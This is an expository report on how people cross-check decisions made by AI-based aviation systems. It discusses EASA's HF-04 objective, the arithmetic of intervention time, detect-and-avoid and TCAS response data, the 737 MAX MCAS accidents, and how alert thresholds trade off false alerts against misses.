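# Aviation AI cross-checks: timely information, time to intervene, and situation awareness

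## What the requirement says and the ideas it rests on

A cross-check is a second party's check of a decision or action before it takes effect or while someone can still reverse it. Pilots and air traffic controllers routinely cross-check each other. Manufacturers are now developing equipment in which a trained model makes some of the decisions, so a person has to check the model's output instead of a colleague's. The check is of little use if the information arrives too late to stop or change the action, and it can do harm if the person loses track of the flight or the traffic while checking.

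Lowering the landing gear is a simple case. In a typical two-pilot airliner on approach, the pilot flying calls for the gear. The other pilot checks that the airspeed does not exceed the aircraft type's maximum for extending the gear, then moves the lever and reads the indicator lights. If the aircraft is too fast, the second pilot says so and leaves the lever alone. Once the gear is lowered, both pilots know that it is down and that the extra drag is slowing the aircraft.

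The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes an imaginary AI-based co-pilot, Proxima, in its Concept Paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024). Proxima is designed for large transport aeroplanes with one human pilot. In EASA's scenario, that pilot is descending towards Frankfurt when the automated flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects, so the pilot has to fly by hand until landing. Proxima can extend the landing gear by itself, but EASA writes elsewhere in the paper that a system with this capability has to inform the crew beforehand, because the gear affects the aircraft's performance. A message about the gear may therefore arrive while the pilot is busy flying. The pilot has to notice it, check the speed, and accept or refuse, all while keeping track of the approach. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot flying makes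 the decision and the less busy pilot checks it, but here the system makes the decision and the only pilot on board has to check it while flying.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI-based systems by how decisions and actions are divided between the system and its end user. An AI-based system is aircraft or air traffic equipment with at least one AI component, and the end user is the pilot, controller or other operator who works with it during operations.

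| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | Enhanced detection of nearby traffic |
| 1B | Supports a decision that the person takes | Full | Suggesting where to divert |
| 2A | Decides under direction and acts, with a fixed division of tasks | Full | Taxiing along a route the crew has confirmed |
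| 2B | Decides under supervision and acts, with tasks shifting in real time | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person can override when safety demands it | Limited, upon an alert | One operator overseeing a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable | Fully autonomous flight |

Issue 02 gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 in a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors. This level covers systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct contact with an end user and no link to decision-making.

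Cross-checks become a design problem at Level 2. At Level 1 the person makes every decision, so weighing the system's suggestions is already part of the job. A Level 2 system can select and carry out an action, though the person can still override it. EASA separates 2A from 2B by authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval. At Level 2A the end user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B the end user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions in what EASA calls "relative independence". *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) places the critical threshold between these two levels. Up to 2A one can argue that AI is just more automation, whereas no AI-based system in civil aviation today negotiates with people, changes priorities and starts tasks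 on its own initiative.

An experimental auto-taxi system from Boeing, which EASA includes as a use case, shows how a 2A cross-check works. The system processes the taxi clearance that the controller gives by radio, plans a route and displays it. The crew activates the system only after confirming that the route is right. However, the system reads the clearance back to the controller automatically, without separate human approval. The use case acknowledges that this amounts to partial authority, which is the mark of Level 2B, but still classifies the system as 2A because it fits 2A in all other respects. This seems to conflict with the general rule in the same document, under which a system takes the highest level that any of its capabilities reaches. An applicant with a mostly-2A system could reasonably be unsure which objectives apply.

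### Objective HF-04, clause by clause

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance, and EASA (2026) has since put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment. In Issue 02, each human factors objective has a number beginning with HF, and most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of satisfying the objective that the agency expects to accept. Under HF-04, the objective on cross-checks, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should give the system the ability to "request a cross-check validation from the end user" when the system takes a decision that requires validation under procedures. Only the means of compliance covers timeliness, intervention and situation awareness.

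Procedures determine when a cross-check is needed. EASA does not list the decisions that need one, but notes that in current operations procedures and operating manuals contain the practice. Presumably, then, the same equipment could generate more requests at one airline than at another, and a manufacturer would have to design for procedures that someone else writes. Displaying a decision for the pilot to find or miss does not count as a "request" for a cross-check.

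The first condition in the means of compliance is that the system should inform the end user "in a timely manner". This is sensibly read as early enough for the person to stop or change the action. The second condition supports that reading, because it says the design must allow timely intervention, given the amount of information provided and the critical nature of the proposed action. More information takes longer to absorb. Criticality is harder to interpret, because a critical action deserves a more careful check, which takes longer, but often comes up when little time remains. For such moments, EASA's guidance on explanations leans towards brevity, on the ground that a long explanation loses its value if the person cannot absorb it. A designer can therefore meet the condition by sending the message earlier or by putting less in it.

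Some work with AI does not require that a person have a chance to intervene before an error. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review, describes "on-the-loop" operations, which run too fast or involve too much data for manual control. In these operations, nobody expects a person to step in before an automation error occurs; the person can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. HF-04 does not allow this arrangement where procedures require validation.

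The next condition is that the end user "maintains situation awareness following this integration of cross-checks". This could mean that the person still understands what is happening with the flight or the traffic after each check, or that their awareness over a whole flight or shift is no worse than it was before cross-checks became part of the job. The word "integration" favours the second reading, but an applicant would want to test both, by measuring awareness in the minutes after a check and by comparing whole sessions with and without the checks.

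The last element is the channel the system uses to reach the pilot. EASA wants the system to offer several modes of interaction and to use the one that best suits the situation. Its examples are a visual message when the auditory channels are loaded and a tactile one when the auditory channels are occupied. The second example was probably meant for a pilot whose eyes are busy, like the one hand-flying over Frankfurt, because as written both examples cover only busy hearing.

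It is also unclear which systems HF-04 covers. Its means of compliance refers to Level 2A, where feedback must let the end user "double check or veto any decision/action", but a note near the start of the same section ties the section's objectives to Level 2B. The formal answer is in Chapter D of Issue 02, where a table marks each objective as applying to every level from 1A to 2B, to 1B and above, to 2A and 2B, or to 2B alone. The marking matters less than one might expect, because EASA already defines Level 2A by the person's ability to cross-check every decision, so designers of 2A systems must provide for cross-checks with or without HF-04. The objective adds more at Level 2B, where the system takes some decisions without approval and the procedures identify those that still need it.

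### The two-person rule

HF-04 applies an existing practice to new equipment. EASA calls this practice the "two man rule", in which a second person cross-checks certain decisions and actions before the first carries them out. EASA says the rule makes errors less likely and keeps the second person aware of the sequence of actions the first is performing. How well second checks catch errors is an empirical question.

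The second effect, keeping someone informed, can make a check worth having even if it never finds an error. Suppose Proxima's gear decisions were always right. The check would catch no errors, and a designer who counted only caught errors would remove it. The pilot would then learn about the gear from the noise and the falling airspeed.

Conversely, a cross-check can catch a speed error and still leave the pilot poorly informed. If the system asks only whether the speed is below the gear limit, the pilot can answer correctly without knowing why the gear is coming down now and not two miles later. Two human pilots are partly protected from this because they see each other's hands move and hear each other's radio calls. An AI-based system gives few such cues unless someone designs them in, so its formal request has to tell the pilot more.

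### Situation awareness and workload

EASA takes its definition of situation awareness from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their status into the near future. These levels are unrelated to EASA's levels of AI. In the landing gear example, a pilot at level 1 has read the airspeed and seen that the gear is still up. At level 2 the pilot understands that the aircraft is too fast for this point in the approach and that lowering the gear would help to slow it. At level 3 the pilot foresees that with the gear down, the speed will soon drop below the target unless someone adds thrust. A pilot with only level 1 awareness can approve lowering the gear without foreseeing this loss of speed, which becomes a problem half a minute later.

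The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This is decent support for designing systems to protect situation awareness, though the count doesn't show how strong the link was or how many studies found none. The same review stresses that people also need to be aware of the AI system's status, its performance, and the information it is working from.

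Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. The National Academies say it is not enough for some members to have the information if the one who needs it does not. A cross-check is one way to get information to that person. Shared situation awareness is narrower and means that members have the same picture of what they both need to know. EASA expects shared situation awareness at Level 2B but not at Level 2A. It adds that a machine has no awareness in the human sense, only a "situation representation", which is data about the environment, the equipment and the end user from which the system can extrapolate.

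Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to that person's capacity. The same approach to landing can be a heavier workload for a tired captain than for a rested one. EASA lists workload management among its human factors themes, but its glossary has no entry for the term.

Situation awareness is the picture that a person builds and updates using attention and working memory. It has no capacity limit of its own, but both of these do. A person can attend to some things only at the expense of others, and working memory holds a handful of items for only seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. When too many messages overload a pilot's attention or working memory, the picture goes out of date.

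A pilot flying by hand might have just heard a new altitude from the controller and be trying to remember it when the request about the gear appears, with three lines of explanation. The pilot reads them, checks the speed and correctly approves the request, but by then has forgotten the altitude and may not notice. The exchange would still count as a success if judged as an error check.

High workload can also narrow a person's thinking. EASA describes "cognitive tunnelling", in which someone under stress focuses too much on one solution and may have no capacity left to consider others. A person in that state may miss a request, or may judge the system's decision only by whether it fits their existing plan. Low workload doesn't guarantee awareness either. EASA expects auto-taxi to reduce the crew's workload by letting one pilot monitor the system instead of steering. That pilot has more attention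 available but fewer reasons to keep track of the situation.

### When the system checks the person

HF-04 concerns a person checking an AI-based system, while other objectives in Issue 02 concern the system checking the person. Under HF-05, the system should identify a suboptimal strategy in complex but normal operations and propose a better one. EASA wants it to describe the alternatives in operational terms, such as time, workload or route miles flown, and to make its reasons available. The end user can reject the proposal, and the system has to act on the rejection. Under HF-07, the system should detect poor decision-making by the end user in time-critical situations, give an alert and assist.

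The person can overrule the system in both cases, but the timing differs. For a foreseeable action such as lowering the gear, the designer can schedule the HF-04 request well ahead. An HF-07 alert responds to a decision the person has already made, and by definition it interrupts when time is short. The consequences of a mistake also differ. An unnecessary request for validation takes up some attention, while a mistaken correction may lead a pilot to abandon a sound plan.

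When a system checks a human decision, the human may end up having to check a machine decision. For example, a controller may choose one way to space two arriving aircraft, and the system may propose another. If the controller lets the system carry out its proposal, the controller then has to check a decision whose supporting arguments they have just read.

### What the text leaves open

HF-04 and its means of compliance give no figure in seconds and no measure of "timely". The closest guidance is in another objective, EXP-15, where EASA leaves the applicant to define when an explanation will be available, taking into account how urgent the situation is, what the end user needs and how the operation would be affected.

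Another gap is whether the gear should stay up or come down if the pilot never answers the request. "Validation" suggests that nothing happens without a yes, but "veto", which appears in the same means of compliance, suggests that the action goes ahead unless someone says no. There is also no limit on how many requests a system may make in an hour, although the twentieth request in a row places quite different demands on a person than a single request does.

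Some of this vagueness may reflect a lack of systems to measure. EASA wrote in 2024 that it had no compelling example of a Level 2 application outside research, so it invented Proxima. A single number would also fit badly, because an aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop while the crew studies a route, but an aircraft close to the runway at approach speed cannot. A method for deriving the number could cover both cases, but HF-04 does not provide one, so the applicant has to work out, for each action, how long the person has before it is too late to intervene and how long the person and the aircraft need to respond.

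## How much time an intervention needs

A person can stop or change a system's action only if the available time is longer than the time the intervention takes, with something to spare:

*available time > required time + margin*

Available time runs from the system's first message to the moment by which the intervention must be complete. Required time is the sum of the steps in between: the person notices the message, reads and understands it, decides what to do, tells anyone else who has to act, and carries out the action, and then the aircraft responds. The margin covers what the sum leaves out, such as an error of a few seconds in a prediction. The sum is slightly cautious because some steps overlap in practice. For example, a pilot can start a turn while still reading back the instruction.

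### An illustrative en-route conflict

This example uses assumed figures to show the arithmetic. Two airliners are converging at the same altitude. An AI-based system at an air traffic controller's position predicts that they will lose separation in 120 seconds, meaning they will be closer together than the rules allow. The system proposes turning one of them. The controller has to validate the turn and then radio it to the pilot.

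| Step | Seconds | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Controller notices the message | 5 | 115 |
| Controller reads and understands it | 15 | 100 |
| Controller decides | 10 | 90 |
| Radio call and the pilot's readback | 15 | 75 |
| Pilot starts the turn | 10 | 65 |
| Turn takes effect | 40 | 25 |

The steps take 95 of the 120 seconds available, which leaves 25. If the system adds an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read, only 5 seconds are left. If the pilot then misses the radio call, repeating it takes another 15 seconds, 10 more than remain, and the aircraft lose separation even though the controller chose the correct turn.

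Of the 95 seconds, 65 come after the controller has decided. A display that counts down to the loss of separation would therefore mislead the controller, because when it shows 60 seconds, it is too late to decide on a turn. A countdown to the last moment when the controller can usefully decide would be a better guide.

The same sum, worked backwards, gives the latest time the message can appear. With an allowance for one repeated call, this is 110 seconds before the loss of separation. Adding time for the explanation makes it 130 seconds, which is earlier than the system made its prediction. The designer could shorten the explanation or have the system predict further ahead, though earlier alerts are less reliable.

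### What makes each step longer

Five seconds to notice a message is plausible for a controller who is already looking at the right part of the screen. People who are busy elsewhere take longer and may not look at all. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes a computer simulation of a day of drone deliveries in which one vehicle had a failing battery. As the simulated agents' task load rose, they put off monitoring until it was too late to help. These agents had to look for the problem themselves, so the result applies better to silent displays than to messages with a sound.

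The time needed for understanding depends mostly on what the system presents. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an imaginary AI tool that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into a landing sequence. The paper lists a recommendation that takes too long to understand as a failure in its own right, because the delay cancels the tool's benefit. It also lists a recommendation that keeps changing. A controller who has spent 12 seconds on one sequence has to start again when another replaces it.

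A controller needs more time to reject a proposed turn than to approve it, because rejecting it means finding an alternative and checking it against the other traffic. A designer who times only approvals will underestimate the time needed in the cases that justify having a cross-check.

The controller can't fully control the radio delay, since another pilot may be talking on the frequency. The aircraft's own response is easier to calculate. An airliner flying at 450 knots and banked at 25 degrees turns at about 1.1 degrees per second, so a 30-degree turn takes roughly 27 seconds. Forty seconds after starting the turn, the aircraft is about 1.7 nautical miles to the side of its old track. Slower aircraft turn much more quickly at the same bank angle, so a designer can't reuse these figures for another aircraft type.

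### Measured times for remote pilots

Some of the most detailed measurements come from remotely piloted aircraft. A remote pilot can't look out of the window for other traffic, so the aircraft carries a detect-and-avoid system that tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the pilot. The pilot has to stay "well clear", meaning far enough away that neither aircraft would normally need an emergency manoeuvre.

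*NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Shively and Fern, 2016) summarises simulations that NASA ran to find out how early the alerts have to come. Its final timeline allows about 15 seconds for the pilot to respond, 10 seconds to agree the manoeuvre with air traffic control and 30 seconds for the aircraft to manoeuvre. These times add up to 55 seconds, and the system gave its "corrective" alert that long before a predicted loss of well clear. A more urgent "warning" alert came 25 seconds before the predicted loss, when the pilot was supposed to manoeuvre immediately and tell the controller afterwards.

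In the last of the three main simulations, pilots took an average of 24 seconds to respond to corrective alerts, including the conversation with the controller, and 14 seconds to respond to warnings. A warning comes 25 seconds before a loss of well clear, so a 14-second response leaves 11 seconds for a manoeuvre that needs about 30. An encounter that begins with a warning is therefore likely to lead to a loss of well clear, but not necessarily to a near-collision, because the closest approach comes about 35 seconds after that loss.

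These results can replace some of the assumptions in the en-route example. The 15-second pilot response replaces the 30 seconds for noticing, understanding and deciding, and the radio exchange falls from 15 seconds to 10. The airliner pilot's 10 seconds have to stay, because in the simulations the same person chose and entered the manoeuvre. The 40 seconds for the turn should also stay, since airliners are faster than the simulated drones and have to keep further apart. The total is then 75 seconds, which leaves 45. The 20-second explanation and one repeated call reduce that to 15.

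This is more comfortable than the original example, but it is probably too optimistic for a controller. The remote pilots were each flying one aircraft in an experiment about avoiding traffic, while a controller may be handling a dozen aircraft when the message appears.

The display also made a large difference. In NASA's first simulation, average response times, including coordination with the controller, were 39 and 45 seconds with two basic displays, and 36 and 32 seconds with more advanced versions that suggested manoeuvres. Using the 45-second figure in the en-route example brings the total back to 95 seconds. Pilots lost well clear in 28% to 55% of encounters in the first simulation, depending on the display, and in 0% to 9% in the last. This improvement can't all be attributed to faster responses, because NASA also changed the alerts and the simulation procedures.

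*Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear* (Santiago and Mueller, 2015) describes what appear to be the first two of these simulations, with 21 professional drone pilots. In the first, alerts came either 80 or 110 seconds before the closest point of approach. More warning time was strongly correlated with staying well clear. However, under the definition used, an aircraft could lose well clear 40 seconds before the closest approach, so the pilots had only 40 or 70 seconds to prevent it. An average response of 45 seconds would use up the shorter period before the aircraft began to turn. An applicant who quotes an alert time therefore needs to say which event it counts down to.

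People can also get less warning than a specification calls for. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested twelve drone pilots with a small radar that could track other aircraft from 3.5 nautical miles away. The corrective alert was supposed to come 60 seconds before a loss of well clear, but the average was 53 seconds under one definition of well clear and 46 under the other. The radar's range explains much of the shortfall. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 100 and 170 knots cover 3.5 nautical miles in about 47 seconds, so a 60-second alert is impossible in that case. Pilots responded to corrective alerts over 5 seconds faster than in NASA's earlier work, but they also obtained the controller's approval less often before manoeuvring, which may account for some of the time saved.

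These response times led to requirements for hardware. The standard for larger drones requires radar that can track other aircraft from 6.7 nautical miles. Monk and colleagues note that some lighter sensors can track them from only about one mile, which would not give a person time to detect the conflict, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

The problem persists in more recent systems. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, cite simulations of an early version of ACAS Xu, a newer detect-and-avoid system that generates its guidance by optimisation. Pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond, including coordination with the controller. They still lost well clear several times, in one case because the coordination took too long. Stroeve and colleagues consider such systems AI-based under EASA's AI roadmap,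 so these measurements are among the closest available for the equipment HF-04 covers.

Short-term conflict alert already warns controllers automatically about conflicts like the one in the en-route example. It projects the aircraft's paths forward and alerts the controller if the aircraft are about to lose separation. Air traffic control providers adjust how far ahead it projects, called the look-ahead time, to suit their own airspace, so there is no single figure to put into the inequality. The look-ahead time is also only an upper limit on how much warning the controller gets. If an aircraft unexpectedly starts a climb that will cause a conflict in 50 seconds, the controller gets at most 50 seconds of warning, even if the software projects further ahead.

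### The five-second assumption in collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last line of defence against a mid-air collision, and all large passenger aircraft carry it. When another aircraft gets too close, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as to climb or descend. Responding to it takes much less time than the en-route intervention because the designers removed most of the steps. The pilot gets one instruction and follows it without having to work out an alternative or ask the controller first.

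TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot will begin to respond within 5 seconds and accelerate the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g. For later advisories in the same encounter, the standard model assumes a response within 2.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.35 g. Londner and Moss (2017) explain in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that any departure from these assumptions can increase the risk of collision.

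A typical advisory calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At 0.25 g, an aircraft in level flight reaches that rate in about 3 seconds, so it should be climbing or descending as instructed 8 seconds after the advisory. An aircraft that is already descending at 1,500 feet per minute when told to climb needs about 11 seconds. Each extra second of delay reduces the vertical distance gained by 25 feet, so 4 extra seconds reduce it by 100 feet. That can be enough to cause a near mid-air collision, which Londner and Moss define as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

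Pilots can meet the assumption in a simulator. Shively and Fern report an average response time of 3.6 seconds to TCAS advisories in an experiment with ten pilots. But pilots responded in only 56% of the 80,955 US encounters that Londner and Moss examined using radar recordings of real flights. Each encounter began with an instruction to climb or descend, and the test was generous: a pilot counted as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

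Many of the other 44% probably had good reasons. US pilots may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it, and TCAS often issues advisories when aircraft are safely separated. About a third of the encounters involved aircraft approaching parallel runways. On those approaches, descending pilots complied with only 7% of advisories to climb. Excluding parallel approaches, though, raises overall compliance only to 62%.

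European data support the same conclusion. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's own article on the study, classifies only 38% as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. The results were markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, which suggests that many pilots were slow rather than unwilling, but almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly. Opposite reactions to climb and descend instructions reached 22%, according to FlightGlobal. More time might help pilots who respond slowly, but not necessarily those who promptly fly the wrong way.

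### Why the average is the wrong figure

If a designer sets the available time equal to the average required time, the intervention will come too late in a large share of cases. The design has to accommodate people who respond slowly, so the inequality needs a high percentile of required time:

*available time > 95th percentile of required time + margin*

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of interventions are complete. A critical action may call for the 99th percentile or higher.

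In the en-route example, suppose that 95 seconds is the average and that the six steps, in the order of the table, have standard deviations of 3, 8, 5, 6, 4 and 5 seconds. These figures are again invented. If the steps vary independently, their variances add up to 175, so the standard deviation of the total is about 13 seconds. If the total is also normally distributed, it exceeds 120 seconds about 3% of the time. Adding the 20-second explanation raises the average to 115 seconds, which is still under 120, but the intervention then comes too late about 35% of the time.

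The steps probably don't vary independently. A tired or overloaded controller is likely to be slow at noticing, understanding and deciding, and a busy frequency may also delay the radio call. If all the human steps are slow together, the standard deviation doubles to about 26 seconds, and the intervention is late 17% of the time even without the explanation. A normal distribution may also understate how often interventions are late, because response times tend to have a long tail on the slow side. A test that measures each step separately in calm conditions and adds up the averages would miss these effects.

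Londner and Moss show a related effect in their simulations of nearly four million dangerous encounters. In one model, every pilot who received a climb or descend instruction had the same 66% chance of responding. In a second model, the average chance was the same, but it varied with circumstances such as whether the instruction reversed the aircraft's direction. The calculated collision risk was higher in the second model because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding mattered most.

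*Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, by Stroeve, argues that validation studies of these systems have paid too little attention to variation in human performance. Stroeve and colleagues also cite simulations in which differences between pilots mattered more than the difference between TCAS and its successor, ACAS Xa. An applicant who improves the algorithm but not the pilot model may therefore be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

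An average response time calculated only from people who responded leaves out those who never did. If 10% of controllers never notice a message, there is no 95th-percentile response time to design for, and sending the message earlier may not help. The designer then has to make the message more noticeable or provide some protection that doesn't depend on a response.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots responding immediately to a fault. Two crashes showed that this assumption could fail. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

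Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later. To stop it for good, the pilots had to follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer and use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim.

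Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a category less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, this classification assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer movement, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the runaway stabilizer procedure if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The passage that the NTSB quotes from the FAA's flight test guide assumes "immediate action" but doesn't specify how many seconds that means.

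Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the stabilizer movement, not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings and conflicting readings.

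Both crews moved the controls promptly. On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS input lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began trimming the nose back up about 3 seconds after it ended. On the Lion Air flight, the crew countered more than 20 inputs over 6 minutes, though not fully at the end. The delay was in recognising that the repeated movements called for the runaway stabilizer procedure. MCAS stopped each time the pilots trimmed against it, which may have made this harder because Boeing expected them to recognise a *continuous* movement. In terms of the inequality, Boeing had allowed almost no time for understanding and deciding.

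The day before, a different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. They noticed the automatic trimming after several inputs and used the cutout switches. They then turned the trim back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. A crew could therefore respond correctly, but this crew did not do so immediately, and a designer could not count on it. The NTSB noted that the three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

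The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data show brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, consistent with the switches being back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The time an intervention needs therefore includes the time the aircraft takes to recover after the crew has taken the right action.

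### What has changed since

In November 2018, soon after the first accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of the sensor fault and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Crews now had better information but still had to make the same diagnosis, and the Ethiopian accident followed four months later. By the time of the NTSB's report in September 2019, Boeing had developed an MCAS update with additional layers of protection.

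The NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing, and then the makers of other large aircraft, to consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume pilots will respond immediately. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear at once. The rules already required alerts to be intelligible when several appeared together, but the FAA had not clearly told manufacturers how to account for multiple alerts in their assumptions about pilots.

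Progress on the testing methods has been slow. Neogi and colleagues reported in May 2025 that aviation authorities had asked two committees of SAE International, an engineering standards body, to address human responses in safety assessments. A subcommittee had begun drafting guidance, but the industry still had no well-established document on how to validate assumptions about crews. Manufacturers did their own analyses using internal procedures.

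Neogi and colleagues argue that a hazard analysis should account for the pilot's response time whenever it relies on the pilot to deal with a fault. If there isn't enough time, or the pilot can't keep enough situation awareness to respond, the analysis may not be able to rely on the pilot. They expect this analysis to become harder as machines take over more of the crew's work, because manufacturers will have less operating history to draw on and will need new experiments to measure response times.

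## When the system should speak: thresholds, false alerts and nuisance alerts

Sending an alert earlier gives a person more time to act, but the alert then depends on a longer forecast, and longer forecasts are wrong more often. For example, two aircraft that seem to be converging may never come close because one of them was already about to turn. Each needless alert takes attention from other work, and people who receive many of them may become slow to act on the alerts that matter. A designer who moves an alert earlier to satisfy the time inequality therefore also has to work out how many of the alerts will still be correct.

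### How many alerts are true

In signal detection theory, a framework from perception research, an alert for a real conflict is a hit, a missing alert during a real conflict is a miss, and an alert when no conflict exists is a false alert. The hit rate is the share of real conflicts that trigger an alert, and the false-alert rate is the share of safe encounters that do.

A controller who hears an alert cannot tell from the hit rate or the false-alert rate alone how likely the alert is to be true. Suppose 1,000 pairs of aircraft pass near each other and 10 of the pairs are in real conflict. A system with a 99% hit rate alerts for 9.9 of them on average. If its false-alert rate is 5%, it also alerts for 49.5 of the 990 safe pairs, so only about 17% of its 59.4 alerts are true. If its false-alert rate is 1%, it gives 9.9 false alerts, and half of all its alerts are true.

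Writing *b* for the base rate (the share of encounters that are real conflicts), *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alert rate:

*share of alerts that are true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)*

| Real conflicts per 1,000 encounters | Hit rate | False-alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 49.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
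| 100 | 99% | 5% | 99 | 45 | 69% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The share of alerts that are true depends on the base rate of conflicts as much as on the equipment. If better procedures removed nine out of every ten conflicts, that share would fall from 50% to 9% for the system in the second row, with no change to the software. At the original base rate, even a perfect hit rate would leave the share at about 50%. To raise it to 90%, the designer would have to cut the false-alert rate to about one in 900 safe encounters.

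Some studies use "false alert rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. In the first row of the table, that share is 83%, while the false-alert rate as defined here is 5%. An applicant who quotes a false-alert rate needs to say which definition it uses.

### Threshold and forecast horizon

A designer can lower the false-alert rate by improving the forecast or by raising the threshold, which is the amount of evidence required for an alert. Raising the threshold also makes the system miss more real conflicts. In the usual textbook model, the evidence from safe encounters and from real conflicts forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under this model, if the system in the first row of the table raises its threshold until the false-alert rate is 1%, its hit rate drops to 95%. About half of its alerts are then true, but it misses five times as many conflicts as before. At a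 false-alert rate of 0.1%, 89% of its alerts are true, but it misses 19% of conflicts.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) points out that a miss can end in a collision, while a false alert may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary descent. Air traffic control alerts therefore have low thresholds, which are expected to produce many false alerts.

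A longer forecast makes both kinds of error more common. Suppose aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart and the system alerts whenever it predicts they will come closer. Suppose also that its error in predicting their closest distance has a standard deviation of half a mile at one minute ahead, one mile at two minutes and two miles at four. These figures are invented, but prediction error generally grows with the length of the forecast.

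| Forecast | Chance of an alert for a pair that will pass 7 miles apart | Chance of no alert yet for a pair that will pass 4 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Under 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 minutes | 2% | 16% |
| 4 minutes | 16% | 31% |

The designer could set the two-minute forecast to alert at a predicted separation of 6 miles instead of 5. The chance of missing the real conflict then falls from 16% to 2%, and the chance of a false alert for the safe pair rises from 2% to 16%.

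Allendoerfer and colleagues name two timing errors. A "Hit But Late" is a correct alert that leaves too little time to prevent the loss of separation. A "False Alert But Early" is an alert the system would not have given had it waited. Lengthening the look-ahead time reduces late hits but increases early false alerts. In the paper's example, two aircraft are heading for the same point from opposite directions, and one is due to turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds. The software projects both aircraft straight ahead and gives a false alert. Software that included the planned turn in its projection could avoid this false alert without reducing warning time, so better information about intentions may be more useful than a carefully tuned threshold.

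### What controllers do with the alerts they get

A nuisance alert is correct by its own rule but still useless. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe a controller who sees a hazard, starts talking to the pilot and is then interrupted by an alert about the same hazard. Other nuisance alerts go to a controller who isn't responsible for the aircraft. Allendoerfer and colleagues also include alerts for situations that would have resolved themselves, which are often false alerts as this report uses the term.

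The study compared controllers' voice recordings with data on 607 conflict alerts from 5 en-route and 17 terminal facilities in the United States. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en-route alerts and 44% of the terminal ones. None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a loss of the required separation. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts ended so quickly that either the controller must already have solved the problem or there was nothing to solve.

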